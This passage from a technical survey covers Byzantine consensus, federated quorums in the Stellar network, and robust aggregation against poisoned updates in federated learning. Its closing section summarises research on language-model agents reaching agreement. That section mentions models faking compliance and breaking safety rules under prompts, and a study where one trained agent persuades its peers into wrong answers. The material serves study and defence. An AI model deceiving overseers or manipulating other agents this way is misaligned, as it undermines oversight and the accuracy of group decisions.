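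Malkhi and colleagues also introduce the *alive-but-corrupt* fault. A node with this fault sends false messages to make the records diverge, but helps the system make progress if it cannot make them diverge. The idea fits payment networks, where a successful double payment is profitable and a halted network earns no fees. In a large system with thresholds of 70% for nodes and 80% for users, just under half the nodes may be corrupt as long as no more than a fifth of all nodes are fully Byzantine. This is consistent with the one-third bound because the extra corrupt nodes keep answering. But the added protection depends on a guess about motives, which does not apply to nodes that misbehave because of software bugs. The proof that the system keeps making progress also assumes that every user's assumptions are correct. Malkhi and colleagues acknowledge that corrupt nodes might stop cooperating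 once they can deceive even one user.

*Orcaella* (2026) applies the idea to a faster protocol. Users can accept a result quickly or wait for two more message delays to get protection against additional equivocating nodes. If those nodes attack, the system may stop for a while to recover, but results that users accepted after the longer wait remain valid.

### Votes with different weights

Counting nodes works only if someone controls who may join. If anyone can join, one attacker can set up thousands of nodes and outvote everyone else, which is called a Sybil attack. Many blockchains therefore weight votes by *stake*, the amount of the network's currency that a participant has deposited or holds, so an attacker gains no voting power by splitting the same stake among more nodes.

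The same derivation works with weights in place of counts. *SPID-Chain* (2025) shows that consistency requires the overlap of any two quorums to weigh more than all the faulty nodes together, and progress requires the honest nodes' combined weight to reach the threshold. Suppose four nodes have weights of 40, 20, 20 and 20, and a decision requires 67. If the largest node stops, the other three have only 60 and cannot decide. If each node had a weight of 25 instead, any three would have 75 and could still decide.

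Weights can concentrate power even when there are many nodes. In *BlueBottle* (2025), the roughly 100 participants with the most stake run the main protocol, while several hundred others audit them. Coinbase reported that its validators held 12.17% of all the currency staked on Ethereum in the first quarter of 2026, according to José Fernández da Ponte in *The company you keep* (2026). Three operators of that size would together hold more than one third of the stake, enough to block decisions that require two thirds. Fernández da Ponte is president of the foundation behind the Stellar payment network and has an interest in criticising stake, but the 12.17% figure is Coinbase's own.

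### When each node chooses whom to trust

In *federated Byzantine agreement*, which Mazières introduced with the Stellar Consensus Protocol, each node chooses one or more *quorum slices*, and there is no fixed membership list or common threshold. A slice is a set of nodes, including the node that chose it, whose agreement is enough to convince that node. A *quorum* is a non-empty set of nodes that contains at least one slice for each of its members.

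A node's slice can be smaller than the smallest quorum that includes the node. Suppose the hospital's only slice consists of itself, the manufacturer and the warehouse. The manufacturer, the warehouse and the trucking company each have one slice, made up of those three companies. The hospital needs only two others to convince it, but neither of them can agree to anything without the trucking company, so the smallest quorum that includes the hospital contains all four nodes. As Losa, Gafni and Mazières (2019) put it, a quorum in older systems is the same for all participants, while here it depends on whom each participant trusts.

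*Quorum intersection* means that any two quorums share at least one node. No protocol can guarantee consistency without it. Suppose the manufacturer, the trucking company and the warehouse each require the agreement of the other two, and the hospital, a pharmacy and an insurer do the same among themselves. Each group of three is a quorum, and the groups have no member in common, so the first can enter "release" while the second enters "hold". All six nodes are honest, and each finds that everyone it trusts agrees with it, so neither group has any sign of a problem until somebody compares the two records. The six nodes together also form a quorum, which overlaps both groups, but quorum intersection still fails because the two groups do not overlap each other.

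Adding a regulator to every slice would join the groups, provided the regulator is honest. If it tells one group "release" and the other "hold", the record splits as before. To prevent this, quorums must still intersect after the faulty nodes are removed from the system and from everyone's slices. The six nodes could meet this requirement for one faulty node if each accepted as a slice any four of the six that include itself. Any two quorums would then share at least two nodes.

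Nobody can impose overlapping quorums on a federated system, so Mazières makes each node responsible for choosing slices that preserve the overlap, and recommends large ones. He expects a tiered structure to emerge. In his example, four widely trusted institutions each require agreement from three of the four, including itself. Smaller participants require any two of the four, and the bottom tier requires any two of those smaller participants. Two nodes at the bottom may have no trusted node in common and still depend on the same four institutions. García-Pérez and Gotsman's *Federated Byzantine Quorum Systems* (2018) shows that the nodes' separate choices form a traditional Byzantine quorum system, so some established protocols can run on it unchanged.

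Nodes announce their slices in every message, which lets them discover quorums as they vote. A node votes for a statement only if it considers the statement valid, and promises never to vote for a contradictory one. It *accepts* the statement once it belongs to a quorum whose members have all voted for or accepted the statement. It can also accept a statement it voted against if at least one member of each of its slices reports accepting that statement, because those members could together block the node from ever deciding otherwise.

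A node cannot safely act on a statement just because it has accepted it. If every node's only slice is the whole network, any single node belongs to every slice and could cause any other node to accept a false statement. The nodes therefore hold a second vote on whether they have accepted the statement, and act only if that vote succeeds. Even with the second vote, one lying node can block a decision in such a network, but it cannot make honest nodes act on different decisions.

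Software can also choose the slices. *Intelligent Adaptive Federated Byzantine Agreement for Robust Blockchain Consensus* (2025) builds each node's slice from reputation scores and the organisations that nodes belong to. It then checks that every node can reach every other by following links from nodes to members of their slices. If each node has only one slice and needs all of its members, a network that passes this check has the entire network as its only quorum, so it cannot split, but one silent node can halt it.

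### How Stellar's quorums have worked in practice

Stellar is a public payment network whose nodes, called validators, keep copies of one ledger. In *Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?*, Kim, Kwon and Kim (2019) collected the slices of its 62 validators on 8 January 2019, when 18 were already offline. They then simulated further failures, counting a validator as failed once it could no longer get enough agreement from its slices.

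Taking down any one active validator stopped only that validator, but taking down any two of the three run by the Stellar Development Foundation, the non-profit behind the network, stopped everything. This happened because every slice in the network included at least one of those two. In one case, the 18 offline validators and the two removed ones left 28 more unable to decide. Those 48 failures stopped another 12, and the last two validators stopped over the following two rounds.

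Two failures were 4.5% of the 44 active validators, while PBFT tolerates the failure of any share below a third. Kim and colleagues also proved that federated agreement can never do better than PBFT on their measure, which is the smallest number of failures that can break either consistency or progress.

Mazières (2019), in *Safety vs. Liveness in the Stellar Network*, accepted the findings as technically true but objected to the measure. A network with large quorums scores badly because it halts easily, even if it could survive many lying nodes without splitting. Mazières considered large quorums the right choice for payments, since spending the same money twice does far more harm than a delay. He also argued that a federated network recovers from a halt more easily, because each Stellar operator can edit its own slices, whereas the nodes in a closed system must agree on a new membership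 list when they cannot agree on anything. He added that by April 2019 operators had changed the configuration so that no two nodes could halt the network.

His objection to the measure is sound, but it does not address the concern about concentration, which he conceded. One organisation controlled all three critical validators. Easy recovery also depends on operators paying attention, and Kim and colleagues found that 53 of the 62 validators did not change their slices during a month of weekly checks.

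The Stellar network halted for 67 minutes on 15 May 2019. According to the Stellar Development Foundation's *May 15th Network Halt* (2019), Keybase took its validator down for maintenance while several others were unreliable or offline. The foundation's own nodes were running. Stellar co-founder Jed McCaleb told The Block (*Stellar was down for 2 hours*, 2019) that operators had spent months reducing their dependence on those nodes. This meant the network could run without the foundation's nodes, but also that it could halt while they were running.

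No two copies of the ledger diverged during the halt, so the protocol worked as designed. The repair was riskier. The main operators restored progress within about an hour by cutting their own slices down to the most reliable validators, which left four parties at the core. The slices of two of them then no longer overlapped enough with those of the other two to protect consistency, and the operators had to take the network down again briefly to fix this.

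The foundation then released software that generates slices automatically and tools for checking whether quorums intersect. By January 2020, seven organisations formed the core. *Decentralization, double time* (Rice, 2025) describes the arrangement, which has remained since then apart from some changes of membership. Each organisation runs three validators, any two of which can represent it, and a decision needs five of the seven organisations. The network halts if three organisations are unavailable, which takes at least six validator failures, up from two in January 2019. In April 2021, the foundation's validators stopped for more than ten hours, but the rest of the network kept processing transactions (Stellar Development Foundation, *Statement on Halted SDF Validators*, 2021).

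Five out of seven is the same threshold PBFT would use, and it protects against two organisations lying or going silent. The core organisations also agreed to include only one another in their slices. Stellar's core has therefore worked much like a closed group with equal votes, even though the protocol allows every node to choose differently and its inventor argued for favouring consistency over progress. Outside operators can still choose whom to follow, but if they split from the core, they would be on a different ledger from nearly everyone they do business with.

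The foundation planned to have 13 core organisations by the end of 2025, which would raise the number of failures the network could survive from two to four. In the summer of 2026, the Stellar Development Foundation's *MoneyGram, Figure Markets, and Range to Help Secure the Stellar Network* announced three new members, due to be integrated by mid-August. If they joined the existing seven and the core kept the same balance, agreement would require seven votes out of ten and the network would be protected against three failures, as in the second row of the table above. The foundation cannot appoint them by itself. According to Fernández da Ponte, each existing operator decides independently whether to add a newcomer to its slices.

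The Stellar Development Foundation (2026) wrote that in more than a decade nobody using Stellar had ever had to say the network was down. Its own report on the 2019 halt contradicts this, although a 67-minute halt in ten years is consistent with the 99.99% uptime it also cites.

### What the threshold leaves out

The derivation assumes only one thing about honest nodes, that they do not vote for two contradictory answers. It does not depend on whether the value is true. Mazières also requires a node to consider a statement valid before voting for it, but his proof that two contradictory statements cannot both pass relies only on honest nodes not voting for both.

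If all ten nodes relied on the drifted logger, they would enter "yes" at any threshold from six to ten. If one hospital instead voted "no" because of its own thermometer, the others would outvote it at any threshold up to nine. A unanimity rule would let that hospital block the wrong answer but not enter the right one, and it would also let a hospital with a broken thermometer block a correct entry.

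A threshold meant to make the answer accurate would have to account for how often the nodes are wrong and how often they are wrong together, and 2*q* − *n* includes neither.

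## Combining model updates in federated learning, and the honest outliers that get discounted

Nodes that have to agree on a number can average their answers instead of picking one, so that every node's data counts. But a single false number can move the average as far as its sender likes. Most remedies limit the influence of numbers far from the rest, even though such a number may come from the only node that is right.

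### Trimming the extremes

*Approximate agreement* allows honest nodes to finish with slightly different numbers. The numbers must lie within a chosen distance of one another and within the range of the honest nodes' starting values. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, gave a simple protocol for this. In each round, every node sends its current value to all the others, discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest of the *n* values it receives, and averages the rest to get its next value. (If *f* is more than 1, the average includes only the lowest remaining value and every *f*-th value after it, which gives the fastest guaranteed convergence for protocols of this form.)

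Suppose the manufacturer, the warehouse and the hospital start with 4.8, 5.0 and 5.1 °C. The trucking company's faulty node sends 2.0 to the manufacturer and 9.0 to the other two. The manufacturer discards 2.0 and 5.1 and averages 4.8 and 5.0 to get 4.9. The warehouse and the hospital discard 4.8 and 9.0 and get 5.05. The gap between the highest and lowest honest values has shrunk from 0.3 degrees to 0.15. Each round at least halves this gap if *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, so after five rounds the three nodes agree to within a hundredth of a degree.

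A false value can survive the trimming, but only if it lies between two honest ones. At least *f* other received values are as high or higher, and at most *f* − 1 of those can be false, so at least one is honest. The same argument applies to the values that are as low or lower.

The method also works in an asynchronous network if *n* > 5*f*, and later protocols need only *n* > 3*f*. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's result rules out guaranteed exact agreement in such a network, but the nodes can still bring their values arbitrarily close together.

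Trimming each number in a model update separately can produce a result that is not an average of the honest updates. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) gives an example with probabilities. Suppose each node estimates how likely a shipment is to be safe, doubtful or spoiled. Three honest nodes send (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), and a faulty node sends three zeros. For "safe", the four values are 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0, and dropping the highest and lowest leaves 1/6 and 1/6. The other two columns give the same result, so the combined list is (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each number is within the honest range, but they add up to 1/2, so they are not valid probabilities. Any average of the honest lists would add up to 1.

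Keeping the whole list within the honest range prevents this, but requires far too many clients for a large model. Vaidya and Garg prove that an asynchronous network needs (*d* + 2)*f* + 1 clients for lists of *d* numbers, which is more than a synchronous one needs. *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (Dotan, Stern and Zohar, 2022) reports that the early asynchronous protocols also required exponential computation. A list within the honest range may still be a poor estimate of the honest average. *Improved Solutions for Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Centroid Computation* (2023) reports that existing methods of choosing such a list can give an estimate arbitrarily worse than the best available one. Federated learning therefore usually aims for an update close to the honest clients' average, whether or not it lies within their range.

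### Rules for combining updates

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single Byzantine client can make any weighted average of the clients' updates equal any value it chooses. Suppose five hospitals send 1, 2, 3, 7 and 87 as their changes to one parameter, and the hospital that sent 87 is faulty. The average of the four honest updates is 3.25, but the average of all five is 20. The faulty hospital could make the overall average −50 by sending −263.

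*Robust aggregation rules* limit the influence of outliers. In the table, *xᵢ* is client *i*'s update, and ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the straight-line distance between two updates. The last column shows the result of applying each rule to the five numbers, with *f* = 1.

| Rule | Combined update | Clients needed for *f* faults | Result for 1, 2, 3, 7, 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (1/*n*) Σ *xᵢ* | Cannot withstand any fault | 20 |
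| Coordinate-wise median | The median of each parameter | 2*f* + 1 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, the average after dropping the *f* highest and *f* lowest values | 2*f* + 1 | 4 |
| Krum | The *xᵢ* with the smallest Σ ‖*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*‖² over its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours | 2*f* + 3 | 2 |
| Multi-Krum | The average of several updates with the smallest Krum sums, here *n* − *f* of them | 2*f* + 3 | 3.25 |
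| Bulyan | For each parameter, the average of the middle values among updates that Krum selects | 4*f* + 3 | Needs 7 clients |
| Geometric median | The point *z* with the smallest Σ ‖*z* − *xᵢ*‖ | 2*f* + 1 | 3 |
| Centred clipping | *v* + (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *v*) · min(1, *τ*/‖*xᵢ* − *v*‖) | 2*f* + 1 | 4, if *v* = 3 and *τ* = 4 |

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so they can produce incoherent results like the one in the example with probabilities. Krum instead picks one client's whole update, the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours. The sums for the five numbers are 5, 2, 5, 41 and 13,456, so Krum picks the second number, 2. Blanchard and colleagues count only the nearest neighbours because counting every update would let two faulty clients control the choice. One could send an enormous update that drags the centre of all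 the updates far away, and the other could send that centre, which has the smallest total squared distance to the whole set.

Picking one update wastes the other clients' work, and practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that a slightly altered Krum needs only 2*f* + 1 clients.

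Another weakness of Krum is that its distance combines all the parameters, so a faulty client can hide a large change to one parameter among a million small differences. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates, and then, for each parameter, averages only the values closest to the group's median. Because it discards updates twice, it needs more clients, *n* ≥ 4*f* + 3 according to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021).

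Centred clipping uses every client's update but limits its influence. It starts from an estimate *v*, such as the previous round's result, and each client pulls that estimate towards its own update by at most *τ*. Starting from 3 with *τ* = 4, the five pulls are −2, −1, 0, 4 and 4. The last would have been 84 without the limit. The average pull is 1, so the estimate moves to 4, as it would if the last hospital had sent 8,700. The drawback is that someone has to choose *τ*.

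*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) shows that none of these rules works if half the clients may be faulty. The server cannot tell which half is faulty, as with an evenly split yes-or-no vote. To cope with a malicious majority, the server needs other evidence, such as trusted data of its own.

The last column of the table also depends on 87 being false. If 87 comes from an honest children's hospital whose patients really are different, the server should be aiming for 20, and every robust rule that can run on five clients misses that by at least 16.

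### When the outliers are honest

Hospitals' data differ for ordinary reasons, such as specialisation in different diseases (Huang, Ye and colleagues, *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness*, 2023). This *heterogeneity* makes honest updates differ too. Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum excludes it by assuming that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Their introduction also lists bias in how data are distributed between machines as a possible cause of Byzantine failures, a definition under which the children's hospital would count as faulty.

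Most defences still relied on that assumption when *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) showed how badly they performed without it. Suppose an odd number of clients each hold +1 or −1, split as evenly as possible. The average is close to 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return +1 or −1. The result would be the same without the minority, which is nearly half the clients.

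Karimireddy and colleagues then trained models to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In the first test, all 20 clients were honest, and some digits were much rarer than others. In the second, the digits were equally common, but 5 of the 25 clients carried out a *mimic attack*, in which every faulty client sends a copy of the same honest client's update. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent. "Similar data" means that every client had the same mix of digits, and "different data" means that each client had only some of the digits.

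| Rule | No attack, similar data | No attack, different data | The same with bucketing | Mimic attack, different data | The same with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.79 | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
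| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

When clients had similar data, every rule scored within about a point of plain averaging, but when their data differed, the median lost 18 points even without an attack. A score that low corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits. The mimic attack did more damage, and no filter can catch it because the copies are identical to an update that an honest client sent. Under this attack, Krum fell to 37%, while plain averaging, which has no defence, had the highest score.

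As a remedy, the researchers proposed *bucketing*, in which the server puts the clients into random groups of *s*, averages the updates in each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. If the clients hold +1 and −1 and the groups are pairs, about half the pairs average 0, so the median is usually 0. The server also draws new groups every round, so the same client is less likely to be discounted each time.

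The drawback is that one faulty client makes its whole group faulty. If 5 of 25 clients are faulty, pairing them can leave 5 of 13 groups faulty, which raises the faulty share from 20% to 38%. Groups of three could leave 5 of 9 faulty, and no rule works when a majority is faulty.

Bucketing reduces the error from heterogeneity but cannot remove it. Suppose nine of ten clients send 0 and the tenth sends 10. The right answer is 0 if the tenth is lying and 1, the average, if it is honest. The server receives the same ten updates in both cases, so whatever it outputs is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. If the tenth client sends 100 instead, the output is off by at least 5 in one of the cases. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if a share *δ* of the clients may be Byzantine, and honest clients' updates differ from their average by *ζ*² in mean square, then no algorithm can guarantee an error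 below the order of *δζ*², however long the training lasts. The hospital with its own thermometer lost the vote on the vaccine shipment for the same reason, because its honest reading could not be distinguished from a false one.

The exception is when a single model can fit every honest client's data, as a large enough model often can. The honest clients' updates then shrink and become more alike as training goes on, so a false one stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can then reach the best model, provided that the honest clients' updates do not differ too much during training. This would not help two hospitals that label the same kind of scan differently, since no model can match both.

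Nearest-neighbour mixing, a later method from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it. In *PRODIGY*, Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) describe it as more robust than bucketing but slower to compute, and report that the leading defences still degrade considerably when clients' data differ. Their own rule gives less weight to updates that lie far from the others, and also to updates that are suspiciously similar, since colluding clients may send nearly the same thing.

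*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that even centred clipping, which did so well on the digits, can give biased results when clients differ greatly and many of them are outliers. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) still treats some bound on heterogeneity as essential, because robustness is impossible without one. *LEAN* (2026), a method for fine-tuning models across clients with poor connections, assumes that every client is honest, specifically to avoid distinguishing unusual clients from Byzantine ones.

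### An audit with four to six hospitals

Researchers mostly test these rules on 20 to 100 simulated clients of equal size. Real medical federations are smaller and much less equal. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, November 2026) tested the eight rules in the first table on three medical datasets still divided by the institutions that collected them. The heart disease data come from four hospitals with 30 to 199 training records each. The breast cancer data come from six regions and are scored by the C-index, which measures how often the model correctly ranks two patients by survival. The skin lesion images come from six centres with 351 to 9,930 training images each and are scored by accuracy averaged across lesion types, so that rare types count as much as common ones.

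Malkani made each hospital, and then each pair of hospitals, the attacker in turn, which took 54,214 training runs. Another 30,130 configurations could not run because the federation had too few clients for the rule. All the models were linear (for the skin images, on top of a fixed image-recognition network), so the figures may not carry over to training a large network end to end.

Four hospitals are too few for Krum, Multi-Krum or Bulyan to withstand even one fault. The trimmed mean still works, but it is identical to the median, since both average the two middle values. No rule can withstand two faults among four hospitals. With six hospitals, one fault rules out only Bulyan, but two also rule out Krum and Multi-Krum. Bucketing does not help a federation of four, because pairing the hospitals leaves two groups, one of which may be faulty.

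A rule with enough clients can still fail if it weights them by how much data they hold. One centre, which Malkani calls centre 0, has 53.4% of the skin images. To find a weighted median, the server sorts the values and adds up their weights until it reaches half the total, so a client with more than half the weight always supplies the median. The combined update was therefore centre 0's own update, and the other five centres had practically no influence, although all six centres were honest. The weighted geometric median gave the same result.

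This takeover made the model much less accurate for other centres. Centre 1's accuracy on its own patients fell from 74.3% under weighted averaging to 43.1% under the two weighted medians, and centre 4's fell from 48.8% to 33.5%. When centre 0 attacked, both rules adopted its false update in full. The weighted median's overall score dropped to about 12% under most attacks, close to random guessing. Weighted centred clipping also failed, because 53.4% of the weight can outweigh the other 46.6%.

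Weighting is safer if the rule selects updates by counting hospitals before it applies the weights. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum can both work this way, and they kept the damage from centre 0's attack to 3.0 and 1.7 points. Malkani assumed that hospitals report their true numbers of records, but a faulty hospital could gain weight by claiming more than it has.

Malkani measured how much each hospital influenced the combined update, compared with an equal share. Among rules without weights, the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping generally gave the least influence to hospitals whose updates were furthest from the rest, whatever their size.

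In the heart data, that was Switzerland, the smallest hospital, which had between 0.49 and 0.66 of an equal share. The weighted median gave it no influence, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8%, compared with 63.0% under weighted averaging.

In the skin data, the largest centre, Centre 0, had only 0.48 of an equal share under the median and 0.43 under the geometric median, while the smallest centre had about 1.6 times an equal share. The geometric median raised the smallest centre's accuracy on its own patients from 76.6% to 91.3%, but lowered the overall score from 49.6% to 44.2%. In the breast cancer data, Krum picked Canada's update in nearly three quarters of cases, although Canada had only 40 of the 866 training patients. The C-index fell from 82.0 to 69.0.

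Discounting a hospital's updates did not always leave it or its partners worse off. In the heart data, the unweighted median halved Switzerland's influence, but average accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.8%, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital rose from 66.6% to 69.8%.

The audit also separates two kinds of loss that earlier tests combined. When a large hospital turns Byzantine, it sends false updates and stops sending honest ones. For every attack, Malkani trained a control model without the attacker, using the same batches of data from the remaining hospitals. The gap between the fully honest model and the control measures the harm from losing the hospital's data, and the gap between the control and the attacked model measures the harm from the false updates.

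When centre 0 attacked in the skin data, the unweighted median lost 7.5 points to missing data and 3.8 to the attack. Plain averaging lost 10.6 and 8.5, and the weighted median lost 11.4 and 25.1. When the Cleveland hospital attacked in the heart data, the median shut out the false updates completely and lost nothing to the attack, but it still lost 19.1 points to missing data. Plain averaging lost 15.4 points in total, so the median's protection was of no practical use there.

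### What the lost accuracy buys

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, make the standard case for putting up with some loss. Suppose *m* clients each hold *N* examples from the same source, and a share *α* of the clients is Byzantine. They show that no algorithm can bring the error below the order of

*α*/√*N* + 1/√(*Nm*).

The first term is the error that faulty clients add, and the second is ordinary sampling error. For a standard class of well-behaved problems, no rule comes closer to this limit than the trimmed mean, so Yin and colleagues call the added error unavoidable.

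Under their assumptions, which include that all the data come from the same source, the added error also falls as each client collects more data. But when honest clients' data differ, the *δζ*² error remains no matter how much data each client has, so a children's hospital could double its records and still count as an outlier.

In Malkani's figures, plain averaging lost 8.8 points on the breast cancer data and 9.4 on the skin data when there was one attacker, averaged over the attacks and attackers. The robust rules lost 1.5 to 2.9 points on the breast cancer data and 2.2 to 5.5 on the skin data. The rules differ far more in how many points they lose when nobody attacks. On the breast cancer data, the median scores 2.8 points below averaging if everyone is honest and roughly 3 to 4.5 points above it if one region attacks, so it is worth using only if an attack affects at least 38% to 47%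 of training runs. Centred clipping loses only 0.1 points when everyone is honest, so it is worth using even if attacks affect just 2% of runs.

That comparison probably undervalues protection. It averages results over a fixed set of attacks, but one client can do unlimited damage to a plain average of the updates. A hospital might reasonably give up three points every time to avoid a small chance of a useless model.

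However, robust rules do not always protect against attack. On the heart data, the unweighted robust rules scored 64.1% to 65.0% under attack, about the same as plain averaging at 64.3%. In one attack on these data, the faulty hospital set each parameter one standard deviation from the honest average, so its update fell within the normal spread. This reduced accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 0.3 points under averaging and 9.5 points under the median. When the largest breast cancer region attacked, centred clipping, which Malkani recommends overall, lost 8.7 points to the false updates, compared with 3.6 for the median.

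The burden also falls unequally on the hospitals. A discounted hospital may get a model that suits its patients poorly, to protect the others from an attack that may never come. It will often still be better off taking part. By leaving the federation, some hospitals lost as much as 34.4 points of accuracy on their own patients in the heart data and 42.0 in the skin data. The exception was the skin federation under the two weighted medians, where centres 1 to 5 lost at most 0.7 points by leaving, because the model they received was already centre 0's.

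Malkani advises federations to check the model's accuracy at each hospital separately, because the overall averages concealed both centre 0's takeover and the harm to the worst-served heart hospital. The aggregation rules lack this evidence because they only compare updates with one another. A failure at the children's hospital would suggest that its unusual updates contained something the others needed. But the server cannot see the patients' records, so it cannot verify the accuracy that the hospital reports.

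## What happens when language-model agents try to agree

The nodes described so far run ordinary programs, which always respond to the same messages in the same way. A language-model agent reads other agents' messages as text, and it may change its answer because another agent argued well. Researchers have proposed placing such agents inside a Byzantine protocol and have also tested what happens when the agents try to agree just by talking.

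### A quorum of AI modules

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose building critical AI systems out of 3*f* + 1 separate modules, so that the system withstands *f* bad ones. All modules receive the same input, such as sensor data or a user's question, and each proposes an action. They then run a protocol such as PBFT, and the system acts only when a quorum has approved the same action. Free text is hard to compare, so the modules might choose from a short list of commands or labels.

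The proposal starts from the view that nobody can yet make a single model safe enough. Attackers can use prompts to make a model break its safety rules, formal proofs do not scale to large models, and some models fake compliance. deVadoss and Artzt therefore assume that any module may fail. They isolate the modules from one another so a bad one can affect the outcome only through its vote. They also want the modules to differ in design, training data and hardware, and ideally to come from different vendors, so they do not all fail in the same way.

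One example from deVadoss and Artzt is a self-driving car with five modules. Four identify an object on the road as a harmless plastic bag and vote to continue, while the fifth identifies it as a person and votes to brake. The object is a bag, so the car is right to drive on. But if it were a person and only the fifth module recognised this, the votes would be the same and the car would still drive on. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that a majority rule can miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects.

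They suggest that the car could act once three or four of the five modules approve. Only four is safe if one module equivocates, because two groups of three may share only that module.

deVadoss and Artzt also warn that the guarantee fails if one design flaw affects more than *f* modules. If all the modules learned from a reward function that undervalues safety in rare situations, they could "consistently agree on a bad decision". The Space Shuttle's four main computers ran the same software, so its designers added a fifth with independently written software. The paper reports no experiments, so it leaves open how different AI modules would have to be.

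### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether agents can reach agreement without a protocol that decides for them. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round it sends all the others a number and a short justification, reads theirs, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The researchers count the result as *valid consensus* if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it (strong validity).

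If no agent is faulty, ordinary programs can win this game in one round, because they all see the same list of numbers and can all adopt the lowest. In runs without a faulty agent, agents running Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters reached valid consensus only 41.6% of the time. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

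Telling the agents in their instructions that some of them might be malicious lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were malicious. Without the warning, the groups also finished in half the time.

Most failures were timeouts, so the groups lost liveness far more often than they settled on a bad number. PBFT also stops rather than let its nodes diverge, but it does so when the network fails or too many nodes are faulty. Here the network delivered every message on time. Adding one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones made valid consensus rarer, mainly because more runs stalled. No protocol could have guaranteed success in those runs, because strong validity over 51 possible values requires more than 51 agents for each faulty one, so the runs without faulty agents are better evidence of how well the agents can agree.

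Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, compared a similar game with the theory. They used 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, and varied the number of Byzantine agents. With up to seven Byzantine agents, the group satisfies *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, so some algorithm can guarantee agreement, but the agents often failed to agree. In one set of ten runs per setting, they agreed seven times with no Byzantine agents, once with two and three times with four. Allowing 30 rounds instead of 10 did not reliably help. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists, and these agents were not following one.

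The researchers then added a filter that removed the *f* highest and *f* lowest of the other agents' numbers before each agent saw them. Dolev and colleagues used the same trimming in 1986. Agreement rose to about 100%. With no Byzantine agents, the agents agreed in all ten runs when the filter removed six numbers from each end, compared with six out of ten without it. Part of the benefit therefore probably comes from showing the model a narrower range of numbers.

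The filter kept working even when there were too many Byzantine agents for any guarantee, because those agents only pushed towards 0 or 50, where trimming removes their numbers. Anand and Pappas point out that an adversary could evade the filter by choosing numbers within the honest range. They also count any shared number as valid consensus, even if no honest agent started with it.

In both experiments, small models tried to agree on numbers with nothing at stake. The adversaries were also weak. Berdoz and colleagues made each Byzantine agent send everyone the same message, which ruled out equivocation, and they tested only one Byzantine strategy.

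A more capable adversary can lead honest agents to wrong answers as well as stall the group. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one member of a group to persuade the others, which reduced consensus in a number game from 46% to 14%. In debates over exam questions, the honest majority's accuracy fell from 69% to 25%. Existing Byzantine defences did not stop the attack, but training the honest agents against it largely did.

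Each debate had three honest agents and one adversary, so it satisfied *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. The bound gave no protection because it relies on honest nodes applying a fixed rule to the messages they receive, and these agents instead let the messages change their beliefs.

### Agreement and accuracy in stronger models

More capable agents can converge more easily. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes a study in which large groups of them settled on the same choice by conforming. But the number games have no right answer, so they cannot show whether agents that agree are also correct.

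*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) scored the two separately for six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. The agents had to estimate how many workers a business would need in each of three roles. In the *pooling* task, four agents knew the normal workload, and each held one private fact about the following week. In the *reconciliation* task, six agents held overlapping facts. Two of these facts described the same contract in different units, and others covered a second contract and its cancellation.

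The agents exchanged estimates for ten rounds, and the median for each role became the group's answer. Gao counted a group as accurate if its answer was within one worker of the correct figure for every role. A group counted as agreeing if its members' own final estimates were within one worker of each other. No agent was malicious, and nobody told the agents to agree. The table shows the percentage of 240 runs in each row.

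| Task and messages | Accurate | Agreeing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, estimates with explanations | 92.1 | 92.9 | 91.7 |
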